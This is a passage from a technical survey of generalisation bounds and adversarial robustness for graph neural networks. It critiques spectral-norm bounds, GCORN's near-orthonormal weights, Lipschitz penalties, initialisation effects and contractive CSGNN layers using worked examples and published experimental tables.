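Clipping can still reduce the bound if it lowers √K by a larger factor than it lowers the margins. Suppose the last layer is the earlier classifier diag(4, 1) and the first is the identity matrix. Clipping the last layer at 1 reduces the weights' contribution to √K from 7 to 2. The ratio of this contribution to the margin then falls from 7 to 2 for a graph whose averaged features are (0, 1), but rises from 1.75 to 2 for one with (1, 0). Clipping therefore lowers the bound in the same situation where it moves the decision boundary away from an input.

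### Replacing the degree with a spectral norm

Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, replace the degree factor with a power of the propagation matrix's spectral norm. Let P be the propagation matrix, and let training keep ‖Wᵢ‖ ≤ sᵢ and ‖Wᵢ‖_F ≤ sᵢrᵢ in every layer. Up to a constant and a term that shrinks faster with m, the expected loss on new graphs exceeds (1 + ε) times the training loss by at most

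Σᵢ √(M · hᵢ · max(‖X‖²‖P‖^(2(l−1))) · rᵢ² · ∏sⱼ² / m).

Here ε is a small positive number, M is the largest possible loss, hᵢ is the width of layer i, and the maximum runs over all graphs that can occur. For a GCN, ‖P‖ = 1, so the graph factor is 1 instead of d^((l−1)/2). For a message-passing network that sums over neighbours, ‖A‖^(l−1) replaces d^(l−1). On a star with 100 leaves, ‖A‖ = 10 and the largest degree is 100, so over three propagation layers the factor falls from about a million to 1,000. Ju and colleagues describe the spectral norm as strictly smaller than the largest degree, but on a ring both equal 2.

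The new bound also replaces B with ‖X‖, the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix. If all n nodes have the same feature vector of length 1, then B = 1 but ‖X‖ = √n, which is about 25 for the largest PROTEINS graph, with 620 nodes. Averaging over the nodes in the last layer gives a factor of 1/√n that would cancel this growth, but the theorem as stated does not include it. On three sets of collaboration graphs, Ju and colleagues still found the new bound to be smaller than the degree-based bounds at depths of 2, 4 and 6.

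The theorem also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. It assumes that every sᵢ is at least 1, so once all layers are contractive, shrinking the weights further does not lower the bound.

For GCNs with ReLU, a small change to Liao and colleagues' proof also removes the bound's dependence on the degree. They track the norm of the longest node vector, which one multiplication by Â can increase by a factor of up to √d. Tracking the Frobenius norm of all the node vectors together avoids this factor, because ReLU does not increase Frobenius distances and ‖Â‖ = 1. Averaging over nodes then cancels the √n in the Frobenius norm of X. In the PROTEINS example, this change lowers the main term from 285 to 56, but about 3 million training graphs would still be needed to bring the term below 1.

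In the worst case, the norms cannot be removed from such bounds. Ju and colleagues construct data on complete graphs for which, with probability at least 0.1, some network within the norm limits has a generalisation gap of at least a constant times ‖P‖^(l−1)∏sᵢ/√m. This result uses the logistic loss, which grows with the scale of the scores, whereas multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change the error rate. It also concerns the worst network within the limits, and training may find a better one.

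Newer bounds refine the treatment of the graph. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the spectral norms of the weights but replaces the degree with the energy of a constant feature after it passes through the graph convolutions. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) covers multi-layer networks on a single fixed graph, as in node classification on Cora. Bounds built on products of norms still have a different weakness because, as *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out, noise in some directions of the weights reduces the margin much more than noise in others.

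### Stability of the training algorithm

Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, ask how much the trained network changes if one training example changes. An algorithm whose output barely changes when any single example does can't have memorised many of them. This differs from the stability of a network after training, which robustness certificates address. Zhang and colleagues also treat the two separately.

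For a one-layer network trained with T steps of stochastic gradient descent on m nodes, Verma and Zhang prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected gap is at most

O(λ^(2T))/m + (O(λ^(2T)) + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph filter and M depends on the loss. The spectral norm of the weights does not appear, so the theorem supports normalising the propagation matrix but gives no reason to clip the weights. It also assumes smooth activations and treats each node with its neighbours as an independent sample, even though neighbouring nodes share much of this data.

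The power of λ is 1 for Â, but it can be enormous for other filters. The raw adjacency matrix of the four-leaf star has λ = 2, so after 100 steps the power is about 10⁶⁰. The star's normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), also has λ = 2, so the bound is just as useless there. Verma and Zhang still count the normalised Laplacian among the stable filters, because its eigenvalues never exceed 2, whatever the size of the graph. Liao and colleagues similarly object that for some graphs the bound grows with every training step.

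Verma and Zhang report that unnormalised filters led to significantly larger measured generalisation gaps than normalised ones. Because they changed the filter deliberately, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But changing the filter also changes the scale of the features and the course of training, and the comparison does not test the effect of limiting the weights.

### Whether the norms track the measured gap

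Liao and colleagues computed their bound for trained message-passing networks. They published logarithms, which the table converts to approximate values of the bound.

| Data | Training graphs | Largest degree | l = 2 | l = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,002 | 25 | 4,700 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,350 | 88 | 4 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹² |
| IMDB-BINARY | 900 | 135 | 5 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| COLLAB | 4,500 | 491 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

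They acknowledge that all these values are far too large to be informative. A bound can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly, and their synthetic data allow a rough test of this because they assigned the labels at random, so no network can predict new labels better than chance. On random graphs with 180 training examples and a largest degree of 25, the bound for l = 2 was about 5 million. This is about 1,000 times the value for PROTEINS, which has the same largest degree, and the smaller sample accounts for a factor of only 2.4. But it is almost the same as the value for IMDB-BINARY, whose labels are real. They also trained the networks on synthetic data for four times as many passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

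None of the trained networks was contractive. In this design, a matrix W₂ multiplies the sum of the neighbours' messages, and the proof requires d‖W₂‖ < 1 for contraction. On PROTEINS, this means ‖W₂‖ < 1/26. Such a small norm would raise the stated bound, which contains a factor of at least 1/ζ^(l+1), where ζ is the smallest spectral norm of any weight matrix. With ζ = 1/26, 1/ζ^(l+1) is 17,576 for l = 2 and about 12 million for l = 4. This factor comes from a step in the proof that limits the noise relative to the smallest weight matrix, so it is not evidence that contractive networks generalise badly.

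*Query-Efficient Quantum Approximate Optimization via Graph-Conditioned Trust Regions* (2026) trains a GIN to suggest settings for a quantum algorithm and comes closer to a useful bound. Its spectral-norm bound adds about 7.1 to the training loss, whose largest observed value was 8.1. The bound is not a strict guarantee, because it uses that maximum instead of the provable limit on the loss, which is about 187.

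Ju and colleagues use a measure based on the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Adding small noise with standard deviation σ to the weights raises the loss on average by σ²/2 times this trace. In their experiments, the Hessian measure matched the scale of the observed generalisation gaps, while a norm-based bound was orders of magnitude too large. The Hessian depends on both the trained weights and the data, so its trace can be small even for a network with large norms if the noise barely changes the loss. The match is a correlation and does not show that lowering the trace reduces the gap.

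### Interventions that aim at better test accuracy

Ju and colleagues trained networks with noise in the weights to test whether lower sensitivity helps. At each step they drew ten random perturbations, added and subtracted each one from the weights, and averaged the gradients. They fine-tuned pretrained five-layer GINs to predict properties of molecules. The table gives the test ROC-AUC in per cent, which is the chance that the network ranks a molecule with the property above one without it, so guessing scores 50.

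| Method | SIDER | ClinTox | BACE | BBBP | Tox21 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 61.1 | 68.3 | 82.9 | 67.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Weight decay | 61.3 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 68.0 | 78.2 | 71.7 |
| Staying near the pretrained weights | 64.4 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 70.4 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| Weight noise | 65.1 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 76.2 |

Weight noise gave the best result on all five sets. On BACE, it also reduced the gap between training and test loss, especially with only 600 training molecules, and lowered the Hessian trace more than early stopping did. This supports the idea that lower sensitivity to weights improves generalisation. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, gained only 0.2 points on average over early stopping. Keeping the weights near their pretrained values did much better, which fits Ju and colleagues' remark that in fine-tuning their bounds can use the distance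 from the pretrained weights instead of the size of the weights.

None of these methods caps spectral norms, so their results provide little evidence about clipping. Oono and Suzuki's experiment did limit them, and its contractive networks performed poorly, but without training accuracies it is unclear whether they had a larger generalisation gap or failed to fit the training data. The milder penalties used by Gama and colleagues and by Mafi and colleagues did less harm, but neither clearly improved results on clean data.

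### Larger graphs and graphs from another source

The bounds of Liao and colleagues and of Ju and colleagues assume that new graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. Applying a network trained on small molecules to large proteins violates this assumption. Ju and colleagues leave open whether their Hessian measure can predict the generalisation gap in such cases.

With an unnormalised adjacency matrix, a larger graph can raise ‖A‖ and inflate the scores, as can edges added by an attacker. Normalisation prevents this, but the relation between features and labels can still change.

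## Experiments with noisy and attacked node features

A small Lipschitz constant should help most when only the features change, because the propagation matrix then stays fixed and the product bound applies directly. In experiments, GCNs whose weight matrices have singular values close to 1 keep more of their accuracy under noisy and attacked features than ordinary GCNs. The gain often exceeds 10 points on small citation graphs, with little or no loss on clean data where researchers have measured it. The cause is less clear, because the most detailed experiments do not compare against tuned weight decay, and similar gains appear in networks that are far from contractive.

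### How GCORN keeps its weights nearly orthonormal

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks*, propose GCORN, a GCN with nearly orthonormal weight matrices. Each time the network computes its output during training, it divides every weight matrix W by its spectral norm and then applies the following step a few times:

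W ← 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW

Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm applies the odd polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³, described earlier, to each singular value s and pushes it towards 1. Higher-order versions add terms to the polynomial so that each step gets closer to an orthonormal matrix. Gradients pass through the steps, so training takes the orthonormalization into account.

If power iteration underestimates the norm, dividing by the estimate leaves some singular values slightly above 1. A single step corrects this, because 1.5s − 0.5s³ lies between −1 and 1 whenever s is at most 2. Small singular values need more steps to approach 1, so after only a few steps the weights are contractive but not quite orthonormal.

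The extra computation grows with the cube of the layer's width and does not depend on the size of the graph. Training took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8 on Cora, and 78.4 seconds instead of 77.8 on the largest graph.

All the node classifiers in these experiments have two graph convolutions followed by a small ordinary network (the readout) that produces the class scores. The paper does not make clear whether the readout's weights are also orthonormal. If they are not, the readout can enlarge the scores and widen the margins that contractive layers keep small. This would help explain why GCORN stays accurate on clean data, but the whole network might then not be contractive.

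### Expected robustness

GCORN's theoretical motivation is a quantity that Abbahaddou and colleagues call expected robustness. Suppose we draw a graph from the data and add a random perturbation of size at most ε to its features. The network's expected vulnerability is the probability that its output moves by more than a threshold θ. The network counts as robust if this probability is at most some number γ. For a GCN with T layers, they prove that one can take

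γ = ‖W₁‖∞ · … · ‖W_T‖∞ · ŵ · ε / θ.

Here ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W, and the perturbation's size is the largest change at any node. The weight of a walk in the graph is the product of the entries of Â along its edges, and ŵ is the largest total weight of the walks that start at any one node.

The theorem counts walks of T − 1 steps, but it should count walks of T steps, one per layer. On the four-leaf star with self-loops, raising one feature by 1 at every node raises the centre's sum by 1/5 + 4/√10 ≈ 1.46 after one layer. With T = 1, the theorem counts only walks of length zero, which would allow a change of at most 1.

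Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude from the theorem that feature attacks do more damage in dense graphs, because changes spread along more walks. However, when all nodes have the same number of edges, the normalisation cancels this effect by making the weights of the walks from each node add up to exactly 1, both in a ring and in a complete graph. Uneven edge counts raise ŵ, as in the star, but density alone does not.

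The bound on the probability gives no more information than an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The proof shows that a perturbation of size ε moves the output by at most M, then uses Markov's inequality to conclude that the probability of the output moving by more than θ is at most M/θ. If M is below θ, the output never moves by more than θ, so the true probability is zero. If M is at least θ, the bound is at least 1, which holds for any probability.

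The theorem also does not specifically support orthonormal weights. It supports keeping ‖W‖∞ small, and this norm can be as large as 4 for an orthonormal 16 × 16 matrix. The product of spectral norms is a better justification for GCORN, because it equals 1 for orthonormal weights and does not depend on the graph.

#### Random perturbations and the worst case

Abbahaddou and colleagues also state that a network with low expected vulnerability is robust in the worst case, since the set they sample from includes the worst perturbations, but these can be so rare that they hardly affect the probability. Suppose the output is the first of a node's 1,433 features, and the perturbation has length 10. A perturbation in a random direction typically changes that feature by about 0.26 and practically never by more than 5, while an attacker can change it by 10 by putting the whole perturbation on it.

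The paper estimates vulnerability in practice from 100 random perturbations per graph, which cover very little of the space. Its own formula implies that, for a single node with 1,433 features, about 10⁴³² samples are needed for a 95% chance of hitting one particular ball of half the allowed radius. Finding the worst case requires such coverage, but estimating an average does not, so the estimate may settle after 40 samples, as the paper reports.

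The estimate can also mislead when used to compare networks, because it measures the change in outputs that lie between 0 and 1. A GCN with rescaled weights could appear less vulnerable without being any harder to attack. The same problem applies to the paper's finding that random perturbations changed GCORN's output much less than the ordinary GCN's.

GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph of computer science papers. On three sets of proteins and molecules, GCORN was 7 to 9 points more accurate than its baselines under a gradient-based attack, but the vulnerability estimates were nearly identical and so did not reflect this difference.

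### Accuracy under noise and attack

The main experiments perturb node features in three ways. The first adds Gaussian noise with scale ψ. The second, PGD, uses full knowledge of the trained weights to repeatedly adjust the features in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The first two are evasion attacks, while the third, the targeted attack Nettack by Zügner and colleagues, is used here for poisoning.

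The experiments compare GCORN with an ordinary GCN and four defences. GCN-k adds a measure of feature similarity to the message passing, AirGNN adapts its residual connections to abnormal features, and RGCN represents nodes by normal distributions instead of single vectors. The fourth is the Parseval penalty from image classification, which pulls singular values towards 1 during training but does not enforce the limit.

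The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs. "Best other" is the most accurate of GCN-k, AirGNN and RGCN in each test. CS is a co-authorship network of computer scientists.

| Perturbation | Graph | GCN | Best other | Parseval penalty | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ψ = 1 | Cora | 41.7 ± 2.1 | 53.7 ± 2.2 | 55.3 ± 1.2 | 57.6 ± 1.9 |
| Noise, ψ = 1 | CiteSeer | 38.2 ± 1.3 | 49.8 ± 2.1 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 57.3 ± 1.7 |
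| Noise, ψ = 1 | PubMed | 60.1 ± 1.7 | 62.4 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 1.7 | 65.8 ± 1.4 |
| Noise, ψ = 1 | CS | 69.9 ± 1.3 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 78.7 ± 1.2 | 81.3 ± 1.6 |
| Noise, ψ = 1 | OGBN-Arxiv | 66.4 ± 1.9 | 63.0 ± 2.4 | 66.1 ± 0.7 | 67.3 ± 2.1 |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1 ± 2.4 | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 71.1 ± 1.4 |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 61.9 ± 1.1 | 62.1 ± 1.5 | 65.6 ± 1.4 |
| PGD | PubMed | 66.1 ± 2.1 | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 ± 2.1 | 72.3 ± 1.3 |
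| PGD | CS | 71.3 ± 1.1 | 76.6 ± 1.2 | 77.3 ± 0.6 | 79.6 ± 1.2 |
| PGD | OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 ± 0.9 | 63.6 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 68.1 ± 1.1 |

GCORN was the most accurate in all ten tests, and also in all five with the weaker noise of ψ = 0.5. Its gains over the GCN on the first four graphs are far too large to come from variation between runs. The Parseval penalty achieved most of the same improvement. Under PGD, its average gain over the GCN was 6.6 points, compared with 9.1 for GCORN. The two methods differ but both move singular values towards 1, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a detail of GCORN's algorithm.

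OGBN-Arxiv is the largest graph, with 31,971 nodes in the version the paper describes. GCORN's gain there under noise and PGD was less than one point, about the same as the variation between runs. But these perturbations hardly affected the ordinary GCN; doubling the noise lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points. The results on this graph are therefore weak evidence about whether the method works on larger graphs.

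Nettack attacks 40 nodes that are classified correctly at first, so each node counts for 2.5 percentage points. GCORN's gains over the GCN ranged from 6.6 points on OGBN-Arxiv to 22.5 on CS. GCORN beat all four other defences on three of the five graphs, but its lead over the Parseval penalty on Cora was only 0.8 points, which is less than one node per run.

#### Clean accuracy and the size of the noise

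On clean Cora, the GCN reached 79.2% accuracy and the basic version of GCORN reached 78.8%. PGD therefore lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 25 points and GCORN's by about 8. For graph classification, GCORN's clean accuracy was within a point of the GCN's on all three datasets. The paper gives no clean accuracy for GCORN on the other four node classification graphs, so part of its lead under attack on those graphs could come from higher clean accuracy.

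Closer approximations to orthonormal weights gave slightly higher accuracy on Cora. Under noise of ψ = 0.5, accuracy was 77.1%, 78.3% and 78.6% with the first-, second- and third-order versions of the algorithm. This is the closest the experiments come to varying the strength of the constraint, but the differences are smaller than the first version's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

The size of the perturbations is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't explain how it normalised the features or what the PGD budget, a perturbation rate of 15%, is a percentage of. The noise scale also seems to differ between experiments. Noise of ψ = 0.5 reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 68.4%, but in another test, noise of ψ = 5 combined with an attack on the edges left it at 76.7%. A difference in feature scaling might explain this, but without knowing the scale, one cannot convert these results into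 certified radii or compare them with those of other papers.

### Why weight decay might protect against noise

The Frobenius norm of a layer's weight matrix W, not its spectral norm, is the right measure of the layer's average response to Gaussian noise. Suppose a node has 1,433 features and each receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. The noise vector's length is about 0.5 × √1,433 ≈ 19. A contractive layer could in principle pass on all of it, but a weight matrix with 16 orthonormal columns keeps only 16 of the 1,433 directions. After multiplication by W, the mean squared length of the noise is 0.5²‖W‖_F². For orthonormal columns, ‖W‖_F = 4, so the remaining noise has a length of about 2. If the node and its neighbours each have five edges, including self-loops, averaging over the neighbours reduces this to about 0.9.

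The worst-case bound is therefore about 20 times too high for this noise. The average effect is determined by the Frobenius norm, which ordinary weight decay penalises. Orthonormal matrices have the largest possible Frobenius norm among matrices with 16 columns and a spectral norm of at most 1.

Limiting the weights can still help if it makes the network rely on more words. Suppose four words always occur together in papers on biology. A classifier that gives one of them a weight of 1 and ignores the rest gets a signal of 1. Giving each word a weight of 0.5 instead raises the signal to 2 without changing the length of the weight vector or the noise in the score. Capping that length steers training towards the second solution, because larger margins lower the cross-entropy loss.

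Weight decay favours the same solution because it penalises the sum of squared weights. One word with a weight of 1 produces the same signal as four words with weights of 0.25 each, but spreading the weight reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25. A GCN with tuned weight decay is therefore an obvious comparison for GCORN, but Abbahaddou and colleagues do not report one. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that spectral norm regularisation protected against attacks no better than weight decay did on photographs of house numbers. Their result may not hold for citation graphs, which have sparse features and few labels.

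The ordinary GCN may also have been poorly tuned. Its clean accuracy on Cora was 79.2%, compared with 82.7% for the two-layer GCN of Mafi and colleagues. The architectures differ, so this does not prove that the baseline was poorly regularised, but better tuning could plausibly have closed some of the gap under noise.

### Similar gains without contraction

Abbahaddou and colleagues also applied the orthonormalisation to a GIN, which has no normalisation, and called the result GIORN. Under PGD, GIORN's accuracy exceeded the GIN's by 8.1 points on Cora, 14.2 on CiteSeer and 2.5 on PubMed. Under noise of ψ = 1, the gains were 12.2, 9.3 and 1.6 points.

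Contractivity cannot explain these gains. One paper in Cora has 168 links, so the matrix A + I, which a GIN uses to mix the features, has a spectral norm of at least about 14. A contractive layer would therefore need weights about 14 times smaller than orthonormal ones.

Comparing GIN with GCN also shows that a network's Lipschitz bound is a poor guide to which architecture will cope best with noise. With noise of ψ = 1 on PubMed, the ordinary GIN reached 67.3%, more than GCORN's 65.8%, although it had neither a normalised propagation matrix nor a limit on its weights. On Cora, GIORN reached 66.7% and GCORN 57.6%. Under PGD, however, GCORN did better than GIORN on Cora and CiteSeer.

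This is consistent with the scaling argument. Summing ten neighbours instead of averaging them makes both the signal and the noise ten times larger, so the prediction need not become less reliable, even though the bound for the GIN rises. Abbahaddou and colleagues' bound for GINs is looser still. It contains a term that depends on the largest number of neighbours and stays positive at ε = 0, when the features have not changed.

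### Adding a Lipschitz penalty to other defences

In *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks*, Jia, Zou and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines each node's own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. They penalise these bounds during training instead of giving the weights a fixed form. They report higher test accuracy under random noise and consistent improvement when they add the penalty to state-of-the-art defences against attacks.

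Such a penalty may lower the bound without changing any prediction, as clipping did in an earlier two-layer example. GAT has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so a bound holds only when the inputs or attention scores are restricted, and the penalty limits the network's sensitivity only under that restriction.

GCORN's experiments compare it with other defences rather than combining them, so they do not show whether limiting the weights helps a network that already filters its input or changes its message passing. Jia and colleagues combined the penalty with existing defences, and their results suggest that it does help. Higher accuracy alone, however, does not show that a smaller Lipschitz constant caused the improvement.

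### What a gain under attack can establish

The difference in accuracy between a regularised network and an ordinary one under the same attack shows the effect of the whole training method. Training with orthonormal weights changes the spectral norms, but also the gradients, the margins and the number of words the network relies on. The Lipschitz constant alone cannot explain the difference, because rescaling the weights changes the constant without affecting accuracy under any attack.

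Abbahaddou and colleagues do not report the Lipschitz constants of the networks they compare, and these would mean little without the margins anyway. A more informative comparison would give the certified radius m/(√2·L) for every test node, with the readout included in L. Larger radii for GCORN would link its gains to the theory. If its radii were no larger but its accuracy under PGD was still higher, something else would have to explain the gains.

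Their experiments include one certificate, based on randomised smoothing. The network classifies many copies of the input, each with randomly flipped features, and the method returns the most common answer. The share of votes for that answer determines how many feature additions and deletions are guaranteed not to change it. On Cora, GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN at every tested number of additions and deletions. The guarantee covers all attacks up to the given size, including adaptive ones, and rescaling the scores does not affect it. However, it applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network, and it depends on stability under random flips, not on the Lipschitz constant.

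#### Whether stronger attacks would succeed

GCORN is easier to test fairly than many defences. After training, it is an ordinary GCN with particular weights, so there is no filter or detector for an attacker to get around. PGD with full knowledge of these weights comes close to an adaptive attack. It may still miss damaging changes if it takes too few steps or starts from a bad point, and the paper reports neither a range of step counts nor repeated starts. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on accuracy under the strongest attack of the same size.

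This uncertainty matters because Mujkanovic (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that most defences gave little or no improvement against adaptive attacks. The same uncertainty applies to the experiments of Arghal and colleagues and of Mafi and colleagues. The constraint used by Juvina and colleagues at least gives a known limit on the Lipschitz constant L.

### Initial weights and training length

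The scale of the initial weights and the number of training steps might also affect robustness, even without an explicit constraint. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derive a bound for feature attacks on a GCN that contains the following factor for every layer:

2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W*‖

Here W₀ is the initial weight matrix, W* is the matrix that training converges towards, and t is the number of training epochs (passes through the data). They conclude that larger initial weights and longer training make a network more vulnerable.

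The bound does not support this conclusion, because it grows even when the weights do not. Suppose training starts at the optimum, so W₀ = W*. Then the gradient is zero and the weights never change, but after 300 epochs the factor is about 6 × 10⁹⁰ times the true norm. The proof adds the largest possible growth at every step, as if all steps pointed away from zero. Ennadir and colleagues note that 2ᵗ can be replaced by (1 + ηλ)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and that this is roughly 1 + tηλ for small η. But the approximation also requires tηλ to be small. With their learning rate of 0.01, 300 epochs and λ = 1, it gives 4 instead of the correct 19.8.

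If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the influence of the initial weights provably fades during training. Neural networks do not generally have such a loss, so the initial weights can matter in practice. However, the norm of the final weights is easy to measure, and knowing the initial norm as well does not improve the Lipschitz bound.

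In a two-layer GCN, a word that does not occur within two steps of any labelled paper does not affect the training loss. Without weight decay, its first-layer weights therefore stay at their random initial values. With 16 hidden features, adding this word to an isolated paper moves the paper's vector before the activation by about 0.4 if the initial standard deviation is 0.1, and by about 3.6 if it is 0.9. An attacker could exploit such words. Weight decay would limit this by shrinking their weights towards zero.

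In all their GNN experiments, Ennadir and colleagues changed edges rather than node features. They perturbed input features only in a test of a non-graph network on handwritten digits. Four initialisation methods gave similar clean accuracy there, but under a PGD attack of size 0.1 the best and worst differed by about 60 points. In the GNN experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, a larger initial variance made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 points when the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the edges. The paper did not report the norms of the trained weights, so it is unclear whether the more vulnerable networks had larger Lipschitz bounds after training.

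In their experiments on training length, accuracy on attacked graphs first rose during training, then fell while clean accuracy stayed level or still improved slightly. An ordinary GCN stopped at the peak is therefore more robust than one trained longer. Abbahaddou and colleagues trained all their node classifiers, including the ordinary GCN they compared with GCORN, for 300 epochs, the same number as in these experiments. If feature attacks follow the same pattern, stopping that GCN earlier could achieve some of GCORN's accuracy gain without extra computation.

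## Experiments with attacked edges

Eliasof and colleagues tested contractive layers on graphs with attacked edges using CSGNN, a network that updates both the adjacency matrix and the node features. When an attack changed 25% of Cora's edges before training, CSGNN reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary GCN. The theory explains little of this gain. Most of the gain remains without the adjacency update, the theorem for that update contains an error, and bounds for fixed weights do not cover an attack on the training data. The attacks were also not designed to target CSGNN.

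### Contractive differential equations

CSGNN builds its layers from differential equations. An equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the velocity of a point x at every moment. It is contractive if the distance between any two points that follow it never grows.

The Lipschitz constant of f cannot show this. Both f(x) = −x and f(x) = x have constant 1, but the first pulls all points towards zero and the second drives them apart. The one-sided Lipschitz constant distinguishes the two cases. It is the smallest number c such that, for all x and y,

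⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ c · ‖x − y‖².

The left-hand side is a dot product, which is negative when the two points approach each other. For f(x) = −x, c is −1, and for f(x) = x it is 1. After time t, the distance between the points is at most e^(ct) times its initial value, so the equation is contractive if c is at most 0. With c = −1, at most 5% of the distance remains at t = 3.

A network has to replace continuous motion with finite steps, and CSGNN does this with the Euler method, which moves x to x + h·f(x), where h is the step size. For f(x) = −x, the step multiplies x by 1 − h, so it is contractive for h up to 2. But some contractive equations have no safe step size. For example, rotation in a plane preserves all distances, while each Euler step enlarges them by a factor of √(1 + h²).

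### The feature update

Each layer of CSGNN takes one Euler step for the features F and one for the adjacency matrix A. The new features are

F − h · Gᵀσ(GFW)WᵀK,

where G computes the difference between the two ends of every edge, Gᵀ collects the results at the nodes, and σ is a leaky ReLU with a small slope a for negative numbers. W and K are learned matrices, and K is symmetric. If both are the identity, every node moves towards its neighbours. Two connected nodes with features 1 and −1 move to about 0.8 and −0.8 when h = 0.1.

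On an undirected graph, this formula is linear in the features. Each edge appears once in each direction, with differences z and −z, and σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + a)z. The step is therefore

F − h(1 + a) · LFWWᵀK,

where L is the graph's Laplacian with squared edge weights. Eliasof and colleagues note the same cancellation for ReLU. The layers before and after these steps are linear too, so with fixed edges the class scores of a trained CSGNN are a linear function of the features. One could therefore compute its exact Lipschitz constant for feature attacks, without the slack of a product bound.

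Eliasof and colleagues prove that, with fixed edges, the feature step is contractive for small h if K is a positive multiple of the identity. In their main experiments, they instead set W to the identity and train K. For this version they prove only stability, meaning a measure of the differences between neighbours does not grow. The proof requires all eigenvalues of K to be positive, which they do not enforce in the main experiments.

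In this version's linear form, the step multiplies the part of the features matching eigenvalues λ of L and κ of K by 1 − h(1 + a)λκ. The layer is contractive exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1 for every λ and κ. Positive eigenvalues of K are therefore enough if h is small, which goes further than the published theorem. But a negative κ makes neighbours' features differ more. With κ = −1 and h = 0.1, the difference between two connected nodes grows by about 20% per layer.

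The safe step size h can be very small. One paper in Cora has 168 links, so the largest eigenvalue of L is at least 169. With κ = 1, h must be below about 0.012, whereas the hyperparameter search covered values from 0.01 to 1. Smaller learned weights allow larger steps, but an attacker who adds links to that paper lowers the limit again.

### The adjacency update

The adjacency matrix A becomes A + h·σ(M(A)), where M is a linear map with nine learned parameters, k₁ to k₉. The form of M ensures that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the result, and that a symmetric matrix stays symmetric.

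| Parameters | What they scale |
|---|---|
| k₁, k₂ | The matrix itself, and its diagonal |
| k₃, k₄ | The nodes' edge counts, spread over their rows and columns or placed on the diagonal |
| k₅, k₆ | The sum of all entries, spread over the whole matrix or the diagonal |
| k₇, k₈ | The sum of the diagonal, spread over the whole matrix or the diagonal |
| k₉ | Each node's diagonal entry, spread over its row and column |

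The result is a matrix of weights rather than zeros and ones, and its size grows with the square of the number of nodes. The matrix has about 6 million entries for Cora's largest connected part, which has 2,485 nodes, and would have about 29 billion for a graph with 170,000 nodes.

The update is meant to be contractive in the ℓ₁ norm. Let s = |k₂| + … + |k₉|. If one entry of A changes by 1, the terms with k₂ to k₉ change M(A) by at most s in total. Eliasof and colleagues therefore set k₁ = α − s for some α ≤ 0, so that the changed entry shrinks by at least as much as the change spreads. They also require

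h ≤ 2 / (2s − α),

which keeps the shrinkage from overshooting too far below zero.

This argument is correct without the activation but fails with a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. In a two-node example with k₄ = 1, α = 0 and the other free parameters set to zero, k₁ = −1 and the theorem allows h up to 1. The matrices with and without an edge between the nodes differ by a total of 2. Without the activation, a step of h = 0.5 lowers the two edge entries to 0.5 and raises the two diagonal entries to 0.5, so the difference stays at 2. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01, the edge entries fall only to 0.995 while the diagonal entries still rise to 0.5, so the difference grows to 2.99.

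The published proof omits the derivative of the activation from the shrinkage term. Including it gives the sufficient condition −α ≥ s(1 − a)/a, which becomes −α ≥ 99s when the slope a is 0.01. The hyperparameter search kept α between −2 and 0, so s would have to be about 0.02 or less to meet this condition. Moving the k₁ term outside the activation would restore the guarantee for small steps.

#### The two updates together

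Even if each update is contractive on its own, their composition generally is not, as Eliasof and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the features change by ε₁ in Frobenius norm and the adjacency matrix by ε₂ in ℓ₁ norm. Their bound on the change in the final features is

ε₁ + ε₂ · Σ hᵢ · Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ measures how strongly layer i's features respond to a change in the edges. As in the recursion for GCNs, every layer adds new error, which grows with the size of the features.

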